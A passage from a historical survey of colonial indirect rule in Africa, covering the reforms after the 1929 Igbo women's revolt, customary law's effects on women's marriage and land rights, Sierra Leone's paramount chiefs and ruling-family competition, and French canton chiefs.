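*The Land Has Changed* gives more weight to the economy, treating the count as the immediate cause and the fall in palm prices as the deeper one. The women repeatedly complained about prices, and at Umuahia they demanded 10 shillings for a tin of oil. But palm producers were also suffering in parts of Igbo country that did not revolt. Low prices better explain why a tax on women seemed ruinous than why the women burned courthouses.

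### Were the chiefs or the office to blame?

In *The Warrant Chiefs* (1972), the historian A. E. Afigbo traced the system from 1891 to its collapse in 1929. He linked the revolt to a form of rule foreign to the region's political structures. On this view, appointing better chiefs would not have been enough.

Meek's research supports him. Meek often found that the leading men of a community had no warrant, but he did not think giving them one would solve the problem. Even a respected elder had authority only within his own kindred, and he used it together with other elders, usually in public. A warrant made him a judge over strangers who owed him no obedience, so he had to rely on the government's power to enforce his decisions.

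Some warrant chiefs had local support, though the evidence is thin. Okugo's people defended his house. Chiefs in the Ibibio districts sided with their people against the officers and protested against the count. The women did not attack chiefs in every area that revolted, and a few communities later asked to keep their old courts. These examples suggest that a chief could be accepted in his own community, but they do not show that people accepted his authority over a whole court area, which the British needed.

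### The reforms of the 1930s

The government now tried to learn how the people had governed themselves. By the end of 1934 its officers had written 199 reports on local communities, each with a plan for new courts and councils. Their instructions were to obtain the people's consent and not to revive old institutions merely because they were old.

The new courts were smaller and far more numerous. Warri Province went from 52 courts to about 250. Communities chose their own judges, usually elders, family heads or titled men, and some courts had a hundred judges or more. Most courts chose a new president for each sitting, and village courts generally had no permanent clerk. With so many judges, bribery was harder and the position was much less profitable. In Aro Division the elders were horrified when a month's fees came to sixpence each.

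These courts also collected the tax more effectively. Some communities that police had once forced to pay now paid in full within days. The reforms may not have been the only cause, because the government had also lowered the tax in parts of Owerri, and palm prices recovered late in 1934. Hunt reported that corruption had decreased but not disappeared. He had served on the commission of inquiry and was now in charge of the southern provinces, so he was partly judging his own work.

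Letting local people choose their councils also raised the question of who belonged to the community. In the port of Calabar, freeborn members of the Efik trading houses tried to keep descendants of slaves off the new council, although some of the descendants were lawyers, clergy and rich traders. The descendants organized a union and demanded elections. After officials spent months persuading them, the heads of the houses let all members vote.

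The people of the southeast regained much of their say in who judged them, but less control over what their councils could do. The governor had to approve each plan, and British officers could review any court's decisions. Most courts in the eastern provinces had only the lowest grade of powers. Councils discussed their own budgets, but in most places the District Officer still held the money. The women at Opobo had demanded an end to the tax, but no council could vote to abolish it, and half of the revenue went to the government.

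Women gained the least from the new system. According to the National Archives, some won seats on the Native Courts. But most of the new members were male elders and heads of families. Some officers wanted to give the women's associations a formal role. Perham, writing seven years after the revolt, thought the government still knew too little about the associations to do so.

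## Customary law in colonial courts: what it did to women and land

The officers who rebuilt southeastern Nigeria's courts after 1929 had to learn local custom before they could govern by it, as did officials all over British Africa. Their courts were supposed to settle disputes among Africans by customary law, but outside the Muslim societies few peoples had written any law down. Officials therefore asked chiefs and elders, nearly all of them men. The answers affected whether a woman could leave her husband, what she could inherit and whose land she could farm.

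### How officials decided what the custom was

*Hegemony on a Shoestring* (Berry 1992) describes precolonial custom as something people negotiated. Bridewealth, the cattle or money that a groom's family gave the bride's, could take decades to pay. A man with grown sons might still be paying part of his own mother's bridewealth. If a couple separated, what happened to their children and property depended on "how married they were" by then, which the two families argued over by citing the history of the payments.

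Colonial courts needed rules they could apply from one case to the next. But the elders whom officers questioned gave conflicting answers, partly because practice varied and partly because witnesses had interests to protect. When the Kenya Land Commission asked Chief Kinyanjui about evidence he had given eight years earlier, he replied, "What I said depends on whose witness I was."

In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the legal historian Martin Chanock described how early officials in colonial Malawi and Zambia then sifted the conflicting statements for what they took to be the basic rules, which Europeans could apply strictly in later cases. They left many of these rules in office files or published them in anthropological journals. Many colonies never took the further step of codification, which meant writing a single version into a legal code.

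The elders had reasons to describe strict rules. Gayoye (2025), in *The coloniality and evolution of African customary law*, borrows the historian Jane Parpart's term "patriarchal coalition" for the alliance between colonial officials and senior African men. Officials wanted to limit migration to towns and keep the countryside orderly, while elders wanted to keep control of land, bridewealth and the work of women and younger men.

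### The repugnancy clause

Colonial courts could refuse to enforce some customs. The Bodleian Libraries' *Africa*, a guide to the continent's legal history, reproduces an 1876 ordinance for Lagos that let the Supreme Court apply local custom only if it was not "repugnant to natural justice, equity" and good conscience, and did not conflict with colonial legislation. Most British colonies in Africa had a provision of this kind, known as a repugnancy clause.

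The clause contained no list of forbidden customs, so judges relied on their own ideas of justice. In *Rex v. Amkeyo*, a 1917 East African case, Chief Justice Robert Hamilton wrote that "wife purchase" described African customary marriage more closely than "marriage" did. As a result, a woman married by custom lacked a wife's legal protection from testifying against her husband. In 1952 the East African Court of Appeal struck down a Maasai custom of paying compensation for a killing.

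Gayoye notes that British judges enforced British morality, which did not include equality for women. England had only recently let married women own property separately from their husbands. Judges who objected to bridewealth therefore often saw nothing repugnant in a rule that gave a dead man's whole estate to his nearest male relative.

Some judges kept using the clause after independence. In 1981 Kenya's High Court struck down a Kisii custom that let a woman marry another woman. Some thirty years later, a court in Mombasa ruled that the younger woman in such a marriage could inherit.

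### The Natal Code

Britain annexed Natal, on the southeastern coast of Africa, in 1843. Theophilus Shepstone, its first Secretary for Native Affairs, had very little money to govern with. According to McClendon's *A Dangerous Doctrine*, Shepstone created African reserves on the colony's poorest farmland and gave chiefs to communities that had never had one. Chiefs and white magistrates then judged disputes among Africans by customary law, a form of indirect rule that began half a century before Lugard reached Northern Nigeria.

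Shepstone ran the system autocratically, and the colony wrote down customary law partly to restrain him. A board produced the Natal Code of Native Law in 1878. The colony's Legislative Council then spent years amending it, though few members knew anything about African custom. The 1891 version remained in force until 1932, when the government reorganized it without much change.

The Code dealt mainly with marriage, bridewealth and inheritance. It made African women perpetual minors, so even a woman of sixty had a male guardian. A woman who wanted to sue, usually for divorce, had to persuade a guardian to join the case as co-plaintiff.

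The guardian could have a financial reason to refuse, because when a court blamed the wife for a divorce, her father had to return some or all of the bridewealth. Some fathers sent daughters back to husbands who mistreated them. The twentieth-century version of the Code also allowed a husband to "chastise" his wife, which made cruelty harder to prove. A divorced woman lost the guardianship of her children. She could escape these rules only if officials exempted her from customary law or released her from guardianship.

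Some legislation instead encouraged couples to choose each other freely and reduced fathers' powers over their children, according to *The history of the creation of the customary law of marriage*, a study of Natal and Zululand from 1869 to 1985. But the new rules also replaced irretrievable breakdown with guilt as the basis for divorce, and introduced five grounds for divorce from the settlers' common law. Much of what Natal's courts called customary divorce was therefore European in origin.

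### The twins' cattle

McClendon found a 1929 case that shows how the Code worked in court. Nyovana Mazibuko worked in Johannesburg for several years and sent money to his twin brother, Kula, to buy cattle. Nyovana died without an heir and left 38 cattle and 18 goats. Kula kept the animals, but the twins' eldest brother, Dhlozi, claimed them as head of the homestead.

Kula argued that by custom twins were one person, so the surviving twin kept everything. He said the family had acted on this belief at the funeral. On Dhlozi's orders, they had buried Kula's clothes and sticks with his dead twin and given Nyovana's belongings to Kula. Chief Peni Mabaso ruled for Kula, and no witness except Dhlozi disputed the custom.

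Dhlozi appealed to the court of the white Native Commissioner, where Kula and the chief both mentioned that people used to kill one of each pair of twins. Kula lost the case because of this. The commissioner reasoned that if one twin had always died, inheritance between twins could be no more than fifty or sixty years old, whereas Africans had observed primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, "from time immemorial." The Native Appeals Court agreed. It held that nobody could have been present when a true custom began, and called it "a dangerous doctrine" to let a modern practice displace an ancient law.

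The chief's own testimony cast doubt on how old this law was. Under cross-examination, he said "Shepstone laid down" that all property in a homestead belonged to its head.

Other British judges were more willing to let custom change. In a Nigerian case of 1931, Lord Atkin accepted that an old custom could become milder and remain a custom, as long as the community recognized the milder form. Kula would have had a strong case under that test.

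The dispute was between two men, but its outcome protected a principle that also kept daughters and widows from inheriting. This is only one case, and it is unusual because the chief supported change. McClendon reasonably concludes that chiefs did not always defend the strictest version of custom, even though strict versions often benefited them.

### Marriage and adultery in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland

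Chanock's research concerns Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) and Nyasaland, where no code made women minors and the courts made more of the rules themselves. At first, British officials often thought they were liberating African women from tyrannical husbands and elders. Later, as men left to work in the mines and some women moved to the towns, officials began to fear disorder and turned back to the chiefs and elders for help.

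The elders blamed the British for the disorder. They said custom had punished adultery severely and lenient colonial courts had made wives unruly. They wanted the courts to punish adulterers and make divorce harder. Chanock treats these claims as the elders' response to losing control, and so as poor evidence of how people lived before the conquest.

Suppose a man migrated to the copper mines for two years and his wife took a lover or asked for a divorce. He could lose the benefit of the bridewealth he had paid, and his relatives could lose her work in the fields and perhaps a claim to her children. The two families might once have bargained over this, with no fixed rule about the outcome. Under colonial rule, the husband could ask a chief's court to enforce his rights as custom.

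Chanock wrote that British officials seemed unable to imagine a chief without "judicial power," so they gave it to many chiefs who had never had it. Chiefs also helped control women's movements. Gayoye, drawing on Parpart's research on the mining towns, notes that women needed a chief's written permission to travel and had to have a marriage certificate.

Women used the courts as well. The anthropologist Audrey Richards found in the 1930s that Bemba women often pleaded their own cases at the *boma*, or district office. They could end a marriage much more easily than women in societies that traced descent through men. The Lozi paramount chief agreed around 1918–20 to let his court hear cases of adultery, divorce and abduction, which soon dominated its business. By the 1940s, divorce was almost as common among the Ngoni as among the Bemba.

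These divorce rates suggest that chiefs and officials failed to hold marriages together, whatever they declared the custom to be. The rates do not show how well women fared afterward, since a woman who obtained a divorce could still lose her children or her fields.

### Land that belonged to "the community"

The idea that Africans owned land communally came partly from Africans defending their land. In 1894 the governor of the Gold Coast proposed a bill to make all "vacant" land government property. Chiefs, merchants, lawyers and clergymen protested that there was no vacant land because "all land is owned." When officials asked who owned it, they got various answers. According to Berry, "the community" was the answer both sides could accept. The government dropped the bill, and a milder bill in 1897 also failed.

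The doctrine gave people some protection against European companies. When Lever Brothers asked for a large palm oil concession in southern Nigeria in 1908, the government told the company to negotiate separately with every community or descent group that claimed any of the land. The company took its plans to the Congo instead.

But the doctrine did not accurately describe how people held land. An official committee that began work in 1912 heard that Africans in the Gold Coast had been selling land since the 1870s. Its draft report nevertheless endorsed a Yoruba chief's statement that land belonged to a vast family of the dead, the living and the unborn, and added that nobody could sell it. The committee also had a political motive, since it believed that native land tenure and native rule would "stand or fall" together. In Kenya in 1919, Chief Justice Maxwell declared individual ownership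 "absolutely foreign to the mind of any African" untouched by foreign ideas.

Communal ownership also left open which community owned a piece of land and who could speak for it. In the Gold Coast, chiefs claimed rent from "strangers" who planted cocoa, so farmers and chiefs disputed who counted as a stranger. Some chiefs argued that their traditional third of any game or gold from their land entitled them to a third of the cocoa money. In the Nigerian town of Ife, a court controlled by the local king ordered farmers descended from nineteenth-century refugees to pay rent or lose their farms. Chiefs in Sierra Leone gained a similar hold over land.

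Land sales became uncertain. In central Kenya, a seller or his relatives might reclaim land years later, arguing that it belonged to the family or that custom allowed them to buy it back. The Kenya Land Commission recommended compensating the Kikuyu for land lost to white settlers by adding land to the tribal reserve, so the families who had lost their farms got no land of their own.

Women's access to land usually depended on a relationship with a man. Berry notes that in Akan, Yoruba and Kikuyu societies a wife gained the right to farm land belonging to her husband's lineage. That right could be secure while the marriage lasted, but a widow or divorced woman might need her in-laws' goodwill to keep her fields. Some governments later wrote restrictions on women's land rights into law. In Tanzania, a 1963 declaration of customary law let women use inherited clan land but generally not sell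 it.

### The Swynnerton Plan

In the early 1950s Kenya's government abandoned communal tenure for individual title. Kikuyu anger over land had helped cause the Mau Mau uprising. The government was still fighting the rebels in 1954, when Roger Swynnerton, a senior agricultural official, drew up a plan for African farming. Officials were to combine each family's scattered plots into one holding, survey it and register an owner. They expected owners to borrow, invest and grow cash crops. They also hoped that prosperous farmers would be loyal.

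The register usually named one owner, in most cases the male head of the household. It seldom recorded a wife's right to her garden, a widow's right to stay or a tenant's right to farm. The registered owner could sell or mortgage land that his wife had cultivated for years. In the early 1970s, Kenyan courts held that registration extinguished customary claims not on the register.

Many women had weak claims to land under custom, and titling left them with no legal claim, although many families went on honoring the older arrangements. A woman could buy land and register it in her own name, but few had the money.

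### Was tradition invented?

The most influential account of how colonial governments changed custom is the historian Terence Ranger's 1983 essay "The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa." Ranger argued that Europeans mistook a changing continent for one of fixed tribes with fixed customs, and then enforced what they had imagined. Senior men helped because rigid rules strengthened their hold over women and the young. Chanock similarly wrote that legalization had frozen rural status, leaving it "defined and not negotiated." Mahmood Mamdani later treated this kind of custom as a source of coercion in his theory of colonial rule.

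Ranger revised his argument ten years later. He had come to think that "invention" suggested Europeans had created each tradition in a single act and it had not changed since. He now preferred to call traditions "imagined," because Africans had helped create them from the start and had kept reworking them.

In *Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003), Thomas Spear argued that historians had overstated colonial governments' power to manipulate African institutions. The British needed chiefs whom people accepted as legitimate. A chief kept that legitimacy only by looking after the community's well-being, so he could not present just any rule as tradition.

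Berry disputes the claim that customary rules became fixed. She argues that colonial governments tried to fix them but lacked the staff and information. Each official search for the true custom produced new witnesses with new versions. After reviewing fifty years of disputes at Ada in the Gold Coast, one official joked that its people had turned the manufacture of traditions into "a rural industry."

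Shadle (1999), in *Changing Traditions to Meet Current Altering Conditions*, shows that most administrators in Kenya opposed codifying customary law because they thought a code would "crystallize" custom and leave them less room to steer social change. A code might also have let judges and lawyers interfere in courts that district officers wanted to control. Few disputes between Africans reached British officials on appeal, so African court elders usually decided what custom meant. Shadle compared court transcripts from South Nyanza with official accounts of custom there and found that the elders applied it more flexibly than those accounts implied.

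The two sides draw their evidence partly from different kinds of places. Natal had a written code that white judges enforced on appeal, while Kenya had no code and few appeals. The Mazibuko brothers' case also shows that a written rule could decide a lawsuit without ending the argument over custom, since the chief and his witnesses clearly believed in a different rule.

Flexible rules did not necessarily favor women. Berry writes that people's access to land depended on their place in the local power structure and on their ability to win arguments about custom. When the judges were male elders, a woman who could argue her case could still be at a disadvantage.

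### Inheritance after independence

Many African constitutions banned discrimination at independence but exempted customary law on marriage, divorce and inheritance. In Zimbabwe, Venia Magaya lost her claim to her father's estate because of this exemption. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that Shona custom preferred male heirs and that the constitution permitted the discrimination. Magaya was destitute for the rest of her life. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution removed the exemption.

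South Africa's most important ruling on the subject came in 2004. Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, had two young daughters with a carpenter in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town. They lived in a temporary shelter on a site where he meant to build a house, but he died before he could. A magistrate recognized the carpenter's father as sole heir, and the father planned to sell the property. Langa's judgment in *Nonkululeko Letta Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* records that Bhe sued on behalf of her daughters and others in their position and asked for nothing for herself.

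The Constitutional Court of South Africa struck down both male primogeniture in customary inheritance and the section of a 1927 law that had applied it to Africans. According to ESCR-Net's *Bhe v. Magistrate Khayelitsha & Ors*, a summary of the case, the judges found that this section "ossified" an official version of customary law. They ordered the courts to use the general inheritance statute instead, with special provisions for men who left more than one wife. Parliament put similar rules into a 2009 act.

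The judges disagreed about the remedy. *To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law*, a commentary on the judgment, discusses the majority's decision to strike the rule down when the constitution also allowed courts to develop customary law. Justice Ngcobo, who dissented in part, would have changed the custom so that women could inherit under it. The majority's solution gave daughters and widows clear protection at once, but it replaced custom with a general statute in an area where communities might have reformed the custom themselves.

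In 2008 South Africa's highest court, the Constitutional Court, upheld a community's decision to let a woman be chief. The Valoyi people of Limpopo Province had passed over Ms. Shilubana in 1968, when her father, their chief, died without a son. In 1996 the royal family resolved that a woman could now be chief and chose her. Her cousin objected that custom required a man, and two lower courts agreed with him. The Constitutional Court ruled for Shilubana, calling customary law "living law" and accepting that a community could change its own custom. In 1930, by contrast, Natal's appeal judges had rejected the Mazibuko twins' custom because it was new.

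Courts elsewhere have also upheld women's claims, some of them long before Bhe:

| Country and year | Who brought the claim or defended it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1965 | An only child whose uncle had taken over her father's estate | The court found no custom excluding her and said that any such custom had outlived its usefulness |
| Tanzania, 1990 | A woman who had sold clan land, against her nephew's objection | The sale stood, but the nephew could buy the land back within six months |
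| Nigeria, 2014 | A widow whose in-laws told her to leave her home because she had no son | The Supreme Court let her keep it |

Gayoye compares rulings in seven countries and names Zambia, Botswana and Lesotho as states that still exempt customary law from their constitutional bans on discrimination. Even where the law has changed, many families never take an inheritance dispute to court. In a 2017 survey she cites, only 11 percent of Kenyans used the formal justice system, and most settled their disputes in other ways, often through elders.

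## Sierra Leone: paramount chiefs and their long-run effects

The colony of Sierra Leone began in 1788 as a settlement for freed slaves, and at first extended little beyond Freetown, on the coast. British officials dealt with rulers in the interior by treaty. In April 1890, for example, Chief Joseh of Koya promised British subjects free passage and the right to own property and build, and agreed that the governor would judge their disputes with his people. In return, he would receive £10 a year as long as he kept these terms and the roads stayed clean.

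### The Protectorate and the hut tax war

This relationship ended in 1896, when Governor Cardew declared a Protectorate over the interior without the rulers' agreement (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson 2013, *Chiefs*). Britain had recognized the treaty signers as autonomous, but the Protectorate made them subordinates of the government in Freetown.

In 1898 the government introduced a hut tax of 5 shillings a year on small houses and 10 on larger ones. It imprisoned chiefs who refused to pay. Bai Bureh of Kasseh and other chiefs then led an armed revolt, which the British suppressed. After Chief Joseh joined the revolt, a British captain burned down his town, and the government deposed him and jailed him for a year. But Joseh returned to office in 1899, and his younger brother succeeded him in 1907. Most of the other imprisoned chiefs also regained power, so the British governed partly through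 men who had fought them.

### Ruling families

Over the next decade the government made the chiefdom its unit of local administration. Each had a paramount chief, who collected the tax and judged disputes over land and other civil matters. The Tribal Authority elected him for life. It usually consisted of 5 to 15 headmen and lesser chiefs around 1900, and had grown to about 40 to 60 people by the 1950s. A 2009 law requires one member for every 20 taxpayers, but taxpayers do not elect the members.

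Only members of recognized "ruling families" can stand for paramount chief. The 2009 law kept this rule and recognizes only families established before independence in 1961. The number of ruling families in a chiefdom often depends on accidents of inheritance. In Bagbo, the founding chief died in 1884 without sons. His aide took over as regent, and a grandson through a daughter later ruled until 1942. Both men's families gained the right to compete, and Bagbo now has four ruling families. Simbaru has only one, because its first family always had a male heir. Most chiefdoms had a settled number of ruling families by about 1920.

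Later governments found this list of families hard to change. In 1983 President Siaka Stevens installed a party loyalist from outside Mandu's only ruling family as its paramount chief. Rebels murdered the chief in 1991, at the start of the civil war, and Mandu does not recognize his relatives as a ruling family.

### The checks that disappeared

Before the Protectorate, a person in a dispute with his ruler could appeal to a neighboring ruler without giving offense. Colonial law made the paramount chief the highest local authority in civil disputes, so a neighboring ruler's opinion carried less weight.

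Palagashvili (2018), in *African Chiefs*, argues that late precolonial West African chiefs had reason to govern well because they competed with other providers of government and kept any revenue left after paying the costs of governing. British rule reduced the competition and made chiefs' incomes less dependent on satisfying their people. Palagashvili's 2015 dissertation, *Aid and the Role of External Influence in Polycentric Institutions*, adds that outside influence can make it harder for people to complain or leave.

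Sierra Leone's land law probably had this effect. The Provinces Land Act of 1927 made the paramount chief "custodian of the land" and restricted the land rights of "strangers," people born outside the chiefdom. A farmer who left a bad chief for another chiefdom therefore became a stranger there. Palagashvili's argument fits slaves less well than free people, because slaves could not simply choose a better chief. In 1923 about 15 percent of the Protectorate's population was still in servitude, often to the chiefs, and the government did not outlaw domestic slavery there until 1928.

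Chiefs also spent much of the tax on themselves and their staff. Lord Hailey found that in 1948 Sierra Leone's native administrations spent 58 percent of their revenue on administration, mostly payments to chiefs, other officeholders and court members, and 4.6 percent on education. Of the 128 administrations with figures, 72 budgeted nothing for education.

The government also let chiefs call people out for "communal labor," which some chiefs used to bring in their own harvests. In 1966, five years after independence, councillors in Yawbeko chiefdom complained that their chief had taken land and forced people to build roads that benefited his farms. The district officer reprimanded the councillors, who then had to sign a letter of apology.

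### Counting the families

Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to know whether chiefs with more potential rivals governed better. They reasoned that a chief from one of eight ruling families needed more allies than one whose family had no rivals. His family could also lose the office at the next election. In Lower Banta, for example, the ruling Margai family lost the 2009 election after its previous chief had favored relatives in legal disputes. This threat is weak because chiefs are elected for life, so a chief has usually died before his family loses the office.

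No official list of ruling families existed, and the civil war had destroyed many election records, so in 2011 researchers visited all 149 chiefdoms. They interviewed members of every ruling family and the elders, known as "encyclopedias," who preserve local history. Reed and Robinson's *Chiefdoms of Sierra Leone* contains the resulting histories. Chiefdoms had between 1 and 12 ruling families, with an average of 4.

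To check that the number of families was related to power, they measured how concentrated the office had been in each chiefdom by squaring each family's share of the remembered chiefs and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if one family supplied every chief and 0.25 if four families supplied equal numbers. Chiefdoms with fewer families scored higher, as expected.

The number of ruling families in a chiefdom is only a rough measure of competition. Walter Barrows, who studied the chiefdoms of Kenema District, found little open conflict in Simbaru, which had one ruling family, and intense rivalry in several chiefdoms with three or more. Some chiefdoms with two families were quiet, but Lower Bambara, which also had two, was among the most divided.

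### Could something else explain the differences?

Richer places might have attracted more ruling families and also built more schools. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- **Early wealth.** They compared the number of families with hut tax assessments from 1898 to 1902 and found no clear relationship. The records covered only 87 present-day chiefdoms, with gaps where the revolt had been strongest, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate link.
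- **Trade and mining.** The number of families was unrelated to distance from the coast, navigable rivers or the trade routes of 1895, or to mining permits in the 1930s.
- **Railroad and towns.** Chiefdoms with more families were somewhat closer to the 1907 railroad and to the three main towns. The difference for the railroad was about 10 kilometers between the top and bottom quarters of chiefdoms.

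They then compared people within the same district, adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity. Adding the geographic measures reduced the estimated effect on schooling by only about a fifth. These checks make early wealth an unlikely explanation, although ruling families were not assigned at random.

### More families, more schooling

The table compares the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families (1.8 on average) to the quarter with the most (7.7). The last two rows apply the study's estimates to the same comparison.

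| Outcome | Difference in chiefdoms with more families |
|---|---|
| Literacy, and primary and secondary schooling | about 7 percentage points higher |
| Work outside farming | 2.3 points higher, from a base of 11 percent |
| Moderate or severe anemia in children under five | 13 points lower |
| Strangers able to sell their rice land | 10 points higher |
| Attendance at community meetings | about 12 points lower |
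| Clearing brush from roads | about 12 points lower |

The effect depends on the logarithm of the number of families, so the first few rival families matter most. The estimate implies that literacy is about 3 points higher when a chiefdom has two families instead of one, but only about 0.6 points higher when it has eight instead of seven.

The 7-point difference in literacy appears only after these adjustments. Without them, literacy was 31 percent in the chiefdoms with the fewest families and 33 percent in those with the most. Adjusting is reasonable because districts differ in many other ways.

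Chiefs' control over land is one likely reason for the differences. Households in chiefdoms with fewer ruling families were more likely to need a traditional authority's permission to farm a plot. People may invest less in land or a business if a chief can interfere with it.

### Why did the least constrained chiefs get more respect?

In a 2007 survey, people chose between two statements: that citizens should question their leaders more, or that they should have more respect for authority. People in chiefdoms with fewer ruling families were more likely to choose respect and to think that only older people could lead. They also went to more meetings, belonged to more groups and did more communal work, all of which political scientists often treat as signs of healthy local democracy.

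Acemoglu and colleagues think powerful chiefs had captured these groups. Meetings let a chief monitor people and give instructions, while making his decisions look like a consensus. People who depended on him for land or favors also had reason to invest in their relationship with him, and once they had, to want his power to last. One paramount chief in Kono District said of how his people vote, "if I say left they go left." Researchers later found a similar mix of poverty and close cooperation near the Congo's former rubber concessions.

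The survey counted communal labor and road clearing as voluntary cooperation. Chiefs have a history of forcing people to do both, so high participation may partly reflect the chiefs' power to give orders. This supports the capture theory, but also makes these activities poor evidence of civic spirit.

Acemoglu and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that people organized to defend themselves against a strong chief, because the same people expressed more respect for authority. They also tested whether more ruling families simply meant that more people had useful connections. The main results held when they accounted for membership in a ruling family and for having a village headman in the household.

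*Remove or Reform?* (Sawyer 2008) offers a simpler reason for the respect. Chiefs still had considerable support after the war, and people valued them for settling minor disputes. Surveys elsewhere in Africa have also found wide support for chiefs. Villagers can reasonably value having a chief nearby to settle disputes and still be worse off because they have no alternative to him.

Rivalry between families might also make people less willing to work together, even where chiefs have captured nothing. Kpaka (2021), in *Essays on traditional institutions and their impact on economic and political outcomes*, found that chiefdoms with more intense competition for the chieftaincy suffered more civilian deaths in the civil war of 1991–2002, while those where elite families might have shared power suffered fewer. Competition may therefore have improved schooling in peacetime but worsened violence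 during the war. The capture theory explains the respect for chiefs better than rivalry does, but rivalry could account for some of the difference in participation.

### Elected councils and complaints to higher chiefs

Paramount chiefs kept their place in the state after independence in 1961 partly through a political bargain. According to Kpaka, educated politicians and traditional leaders negotiated over who would form the first independent government. The chiefs and those under them remained in effect the only local government until 2004, when the World Bank sponsored a system of elected local councils. The chiefs kept their courts and their control over land after the councils were created.

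Acemoglu and colleagues warn that aid programs meant to strengthen village groups might strengthen the chiefs who control them. A 2023 experiment looked at what villagers thought they could do about a dishonest village chief, who ranks below the paramount chief. Interviewers told each of 907 household heads in 77 southern villages one of several stories about a development project. In some versions the chief took a little of the money, and in one he took half.

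About three-quarters of people told of a hypothetical theft by a chief approved of complaining to elders or higher chiefs. Far fewer approved of threatening the chief or refusing to pay tax. People accepted slightly more forms of punishment if the elders had already blamed the chief. These answers do not show how often anyone complains, but they suggest that villagers expect to discipline a chief through his superiors, which is little help when the paramount chief steals.

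In *Renegotiating State Authority*, Sesay studied three rural protests against multinational mining and farming companies. Some protesters allied with their chiefs, while others bypassed them to get the central government's attention.

### The land laws of 2022

Companies that wanted land had often negotiated with chiefdom councils and left out the families who owned it, according to Namati's *Sierra Leone Newsletter* (2024). In August 2022 Parliament passed two laws to change this. *The Customary Land Rights Act, 2022* (2022) covers family land, joint ownership, collective consent and equality between women and men. SDG16+'s *Sierra Leone enacts land laws that allow communities to protect their lands* explains that the act gives communities the right to refuse industrial projects on their land. The National Land Commission Act set up local land committees, whose members must be at least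 30 percent women. It also provides for the state to title and register all land, according to CIVICUS's *Civil society needs international support*.

The early effects are mostly new institutions and a few agreements. Namati reported in 2024 that the company One More Seed had signed what it called a historic agreement, after long negotiations during which the two laws passed. In February 2025, officials worked with the National Council of Paramount Chiefs to set up committees and land tribunals in Kenema, according to Forum News' *Kenema District Strengthens Land Administration with New Committees and Tribunals* (2025). But FAO's *Land Tenure*, which covers the period since the reforms, reports that chiefs and male heads of lineages still run most land matters in Kenema and Bo.

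Reformers disagree about how large a role chiefs should keep. LSE's *Sierra Leone's land reforms should not cut out traditional leaders* (2024) argues for including them in land reform, but acknowledges that traditional practices can disadvantage women. The government has included them. Kef's *Government Concludes Boundary Harmonization Pilot in Bombali and Port Loko* (2026) reports that paramount chiefs attended the ceremonies in March 2026 that ended a trial of boundary marking in two communities.

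Nationwide land registration still needs another law. Kannah (2026) reported on November 24, in *Land Grabbing, Customary Ownership Concerns Dominate Parliamentary Debate*, that Parliament had debated a bill to create village, chiefdom, district and national committees to oversee registration. Disputes would be dealt with before anyone received a title.

Results from an earlier program suggest this will be difficult. Kpaka studied Chiefdom Land Committees, which combined customary rules with open hearings and representatives of different groups. Three years after chiefdoms adopted them, the formal courts there had more land cases than courts in comparable chiefdoms. The committees apparently brought disputes into the open without settling them. Reaching a court may still have been an improvement for people who previously had to accept a chief's decision.

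## French West and Equatorial Africa: chiefs as tax collectors and labor recruiters

Chiefs under French rule usually had neither their own courts nor office for life, unlike paramount chiefs in Sierra Leone. France grouped its colonies south of the Sahara into two federations. French West Africa, created in 1895, had eight colonies and about 13 million people in 1920, in an area eight times the size of France. French Equatorial Africa consisted of Gabon, the French Congo, Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) and Chad. After the First World War, France also took over parts of two German colonies, Togo and Cameroon.

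### From the governor to the village

Orders in French West Africa went from the governor-general in Dakar to the lieutenant governor of each colony, then to the commandants, the French officials who ran the districts. Below the commandants were the African canton chiefs, each in charge of a group of villages, and below them the village chiefs. The commandant was responsible for taxes, soldiers, forced labor, roads and the courts. Joost Van Vollenhoven, one of the governors-general, wrote that "there is only one" authority in a district, rather than a French one and a native one.

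The French drew cantons for administrative convenience, often across the borders of older states, as Crowder describes in *Indirect Rule* (1964). In the Futa Jallon, a Fulani state in Guinea, they deliberately broke up the existing government. A 1906 report described the policy there as gradually suppressing the chiefs and dividing up their authority.

A 1930s order for Equatorial Africa gave preference to descendants of old ruling families in the choice of canton chiefs, but it also allowed notables who had served the French cause, long-serving soldiers, and clerks or interpreters with four years of satisfactory work. The penalties for a canton chief ranged from a reprimand to loss of salary and dismissal. According to Crowder, the French more often than not chose chiefs for their loyalty or education, whatever custom required.

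### Did French and British chiefs hold the same office?

Crowder was answering Hubert Deschamps, a former French governor. In a 1963 lecture, Deschamps had argued that both empires relied on chiefs and that their practice was very similar. He thought the main difference was that the French had not tried to modernize old African states or create new ones.

Crowder replied that chiefs under British and French rule held fundamentally different offices. A British officer advised a chief who headed a local government with its own court. A chief under French rule was an agent of the commandant. The commandant also judged customary cases, with two local notables to advise him. A friend of Crowder's found the king of Ketu, one of the seven most important Yoruba rulers, waiting outside a French official's office in Dahomey (now Benin). When the friend told the official, he asked whether the king had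 come for a scolding and kept him waiting a little longer. In Kano, by contrast, the British officer called on the emir and spoke to him in Hausa.

Crowder attributed the difference largely to the French ideal of assimilation, which meant turning Africans into French citizens. France had given up assimilation as an official policy, but many of its officials still saw little value in African institutions.

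Crowder was too generous to the British when he called them "scrupulous" about customary ways of choosing chiefs. That description fits neither the emirs of Sokoto Province before 1930 nor the warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria. Crowder himself noted that the Mossi kings of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), the Fulani emirs of northern Cameroon and some chiefs in Niger kept part of their power under the French.

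Later scholars have questioned how sharply British and French rule differed. Gueyap Kounga (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa*, cites a comparison of Ghana and Ivory Coast in which Firmin-Sellers found that doctrine was applied unevenly and that the two systems differed in degree. Letsa and Wilfahrt (2020), in *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule*, note that the power of chiefs varied widely within both empires. Mamdani argues that French rule moved toward indirect rule.

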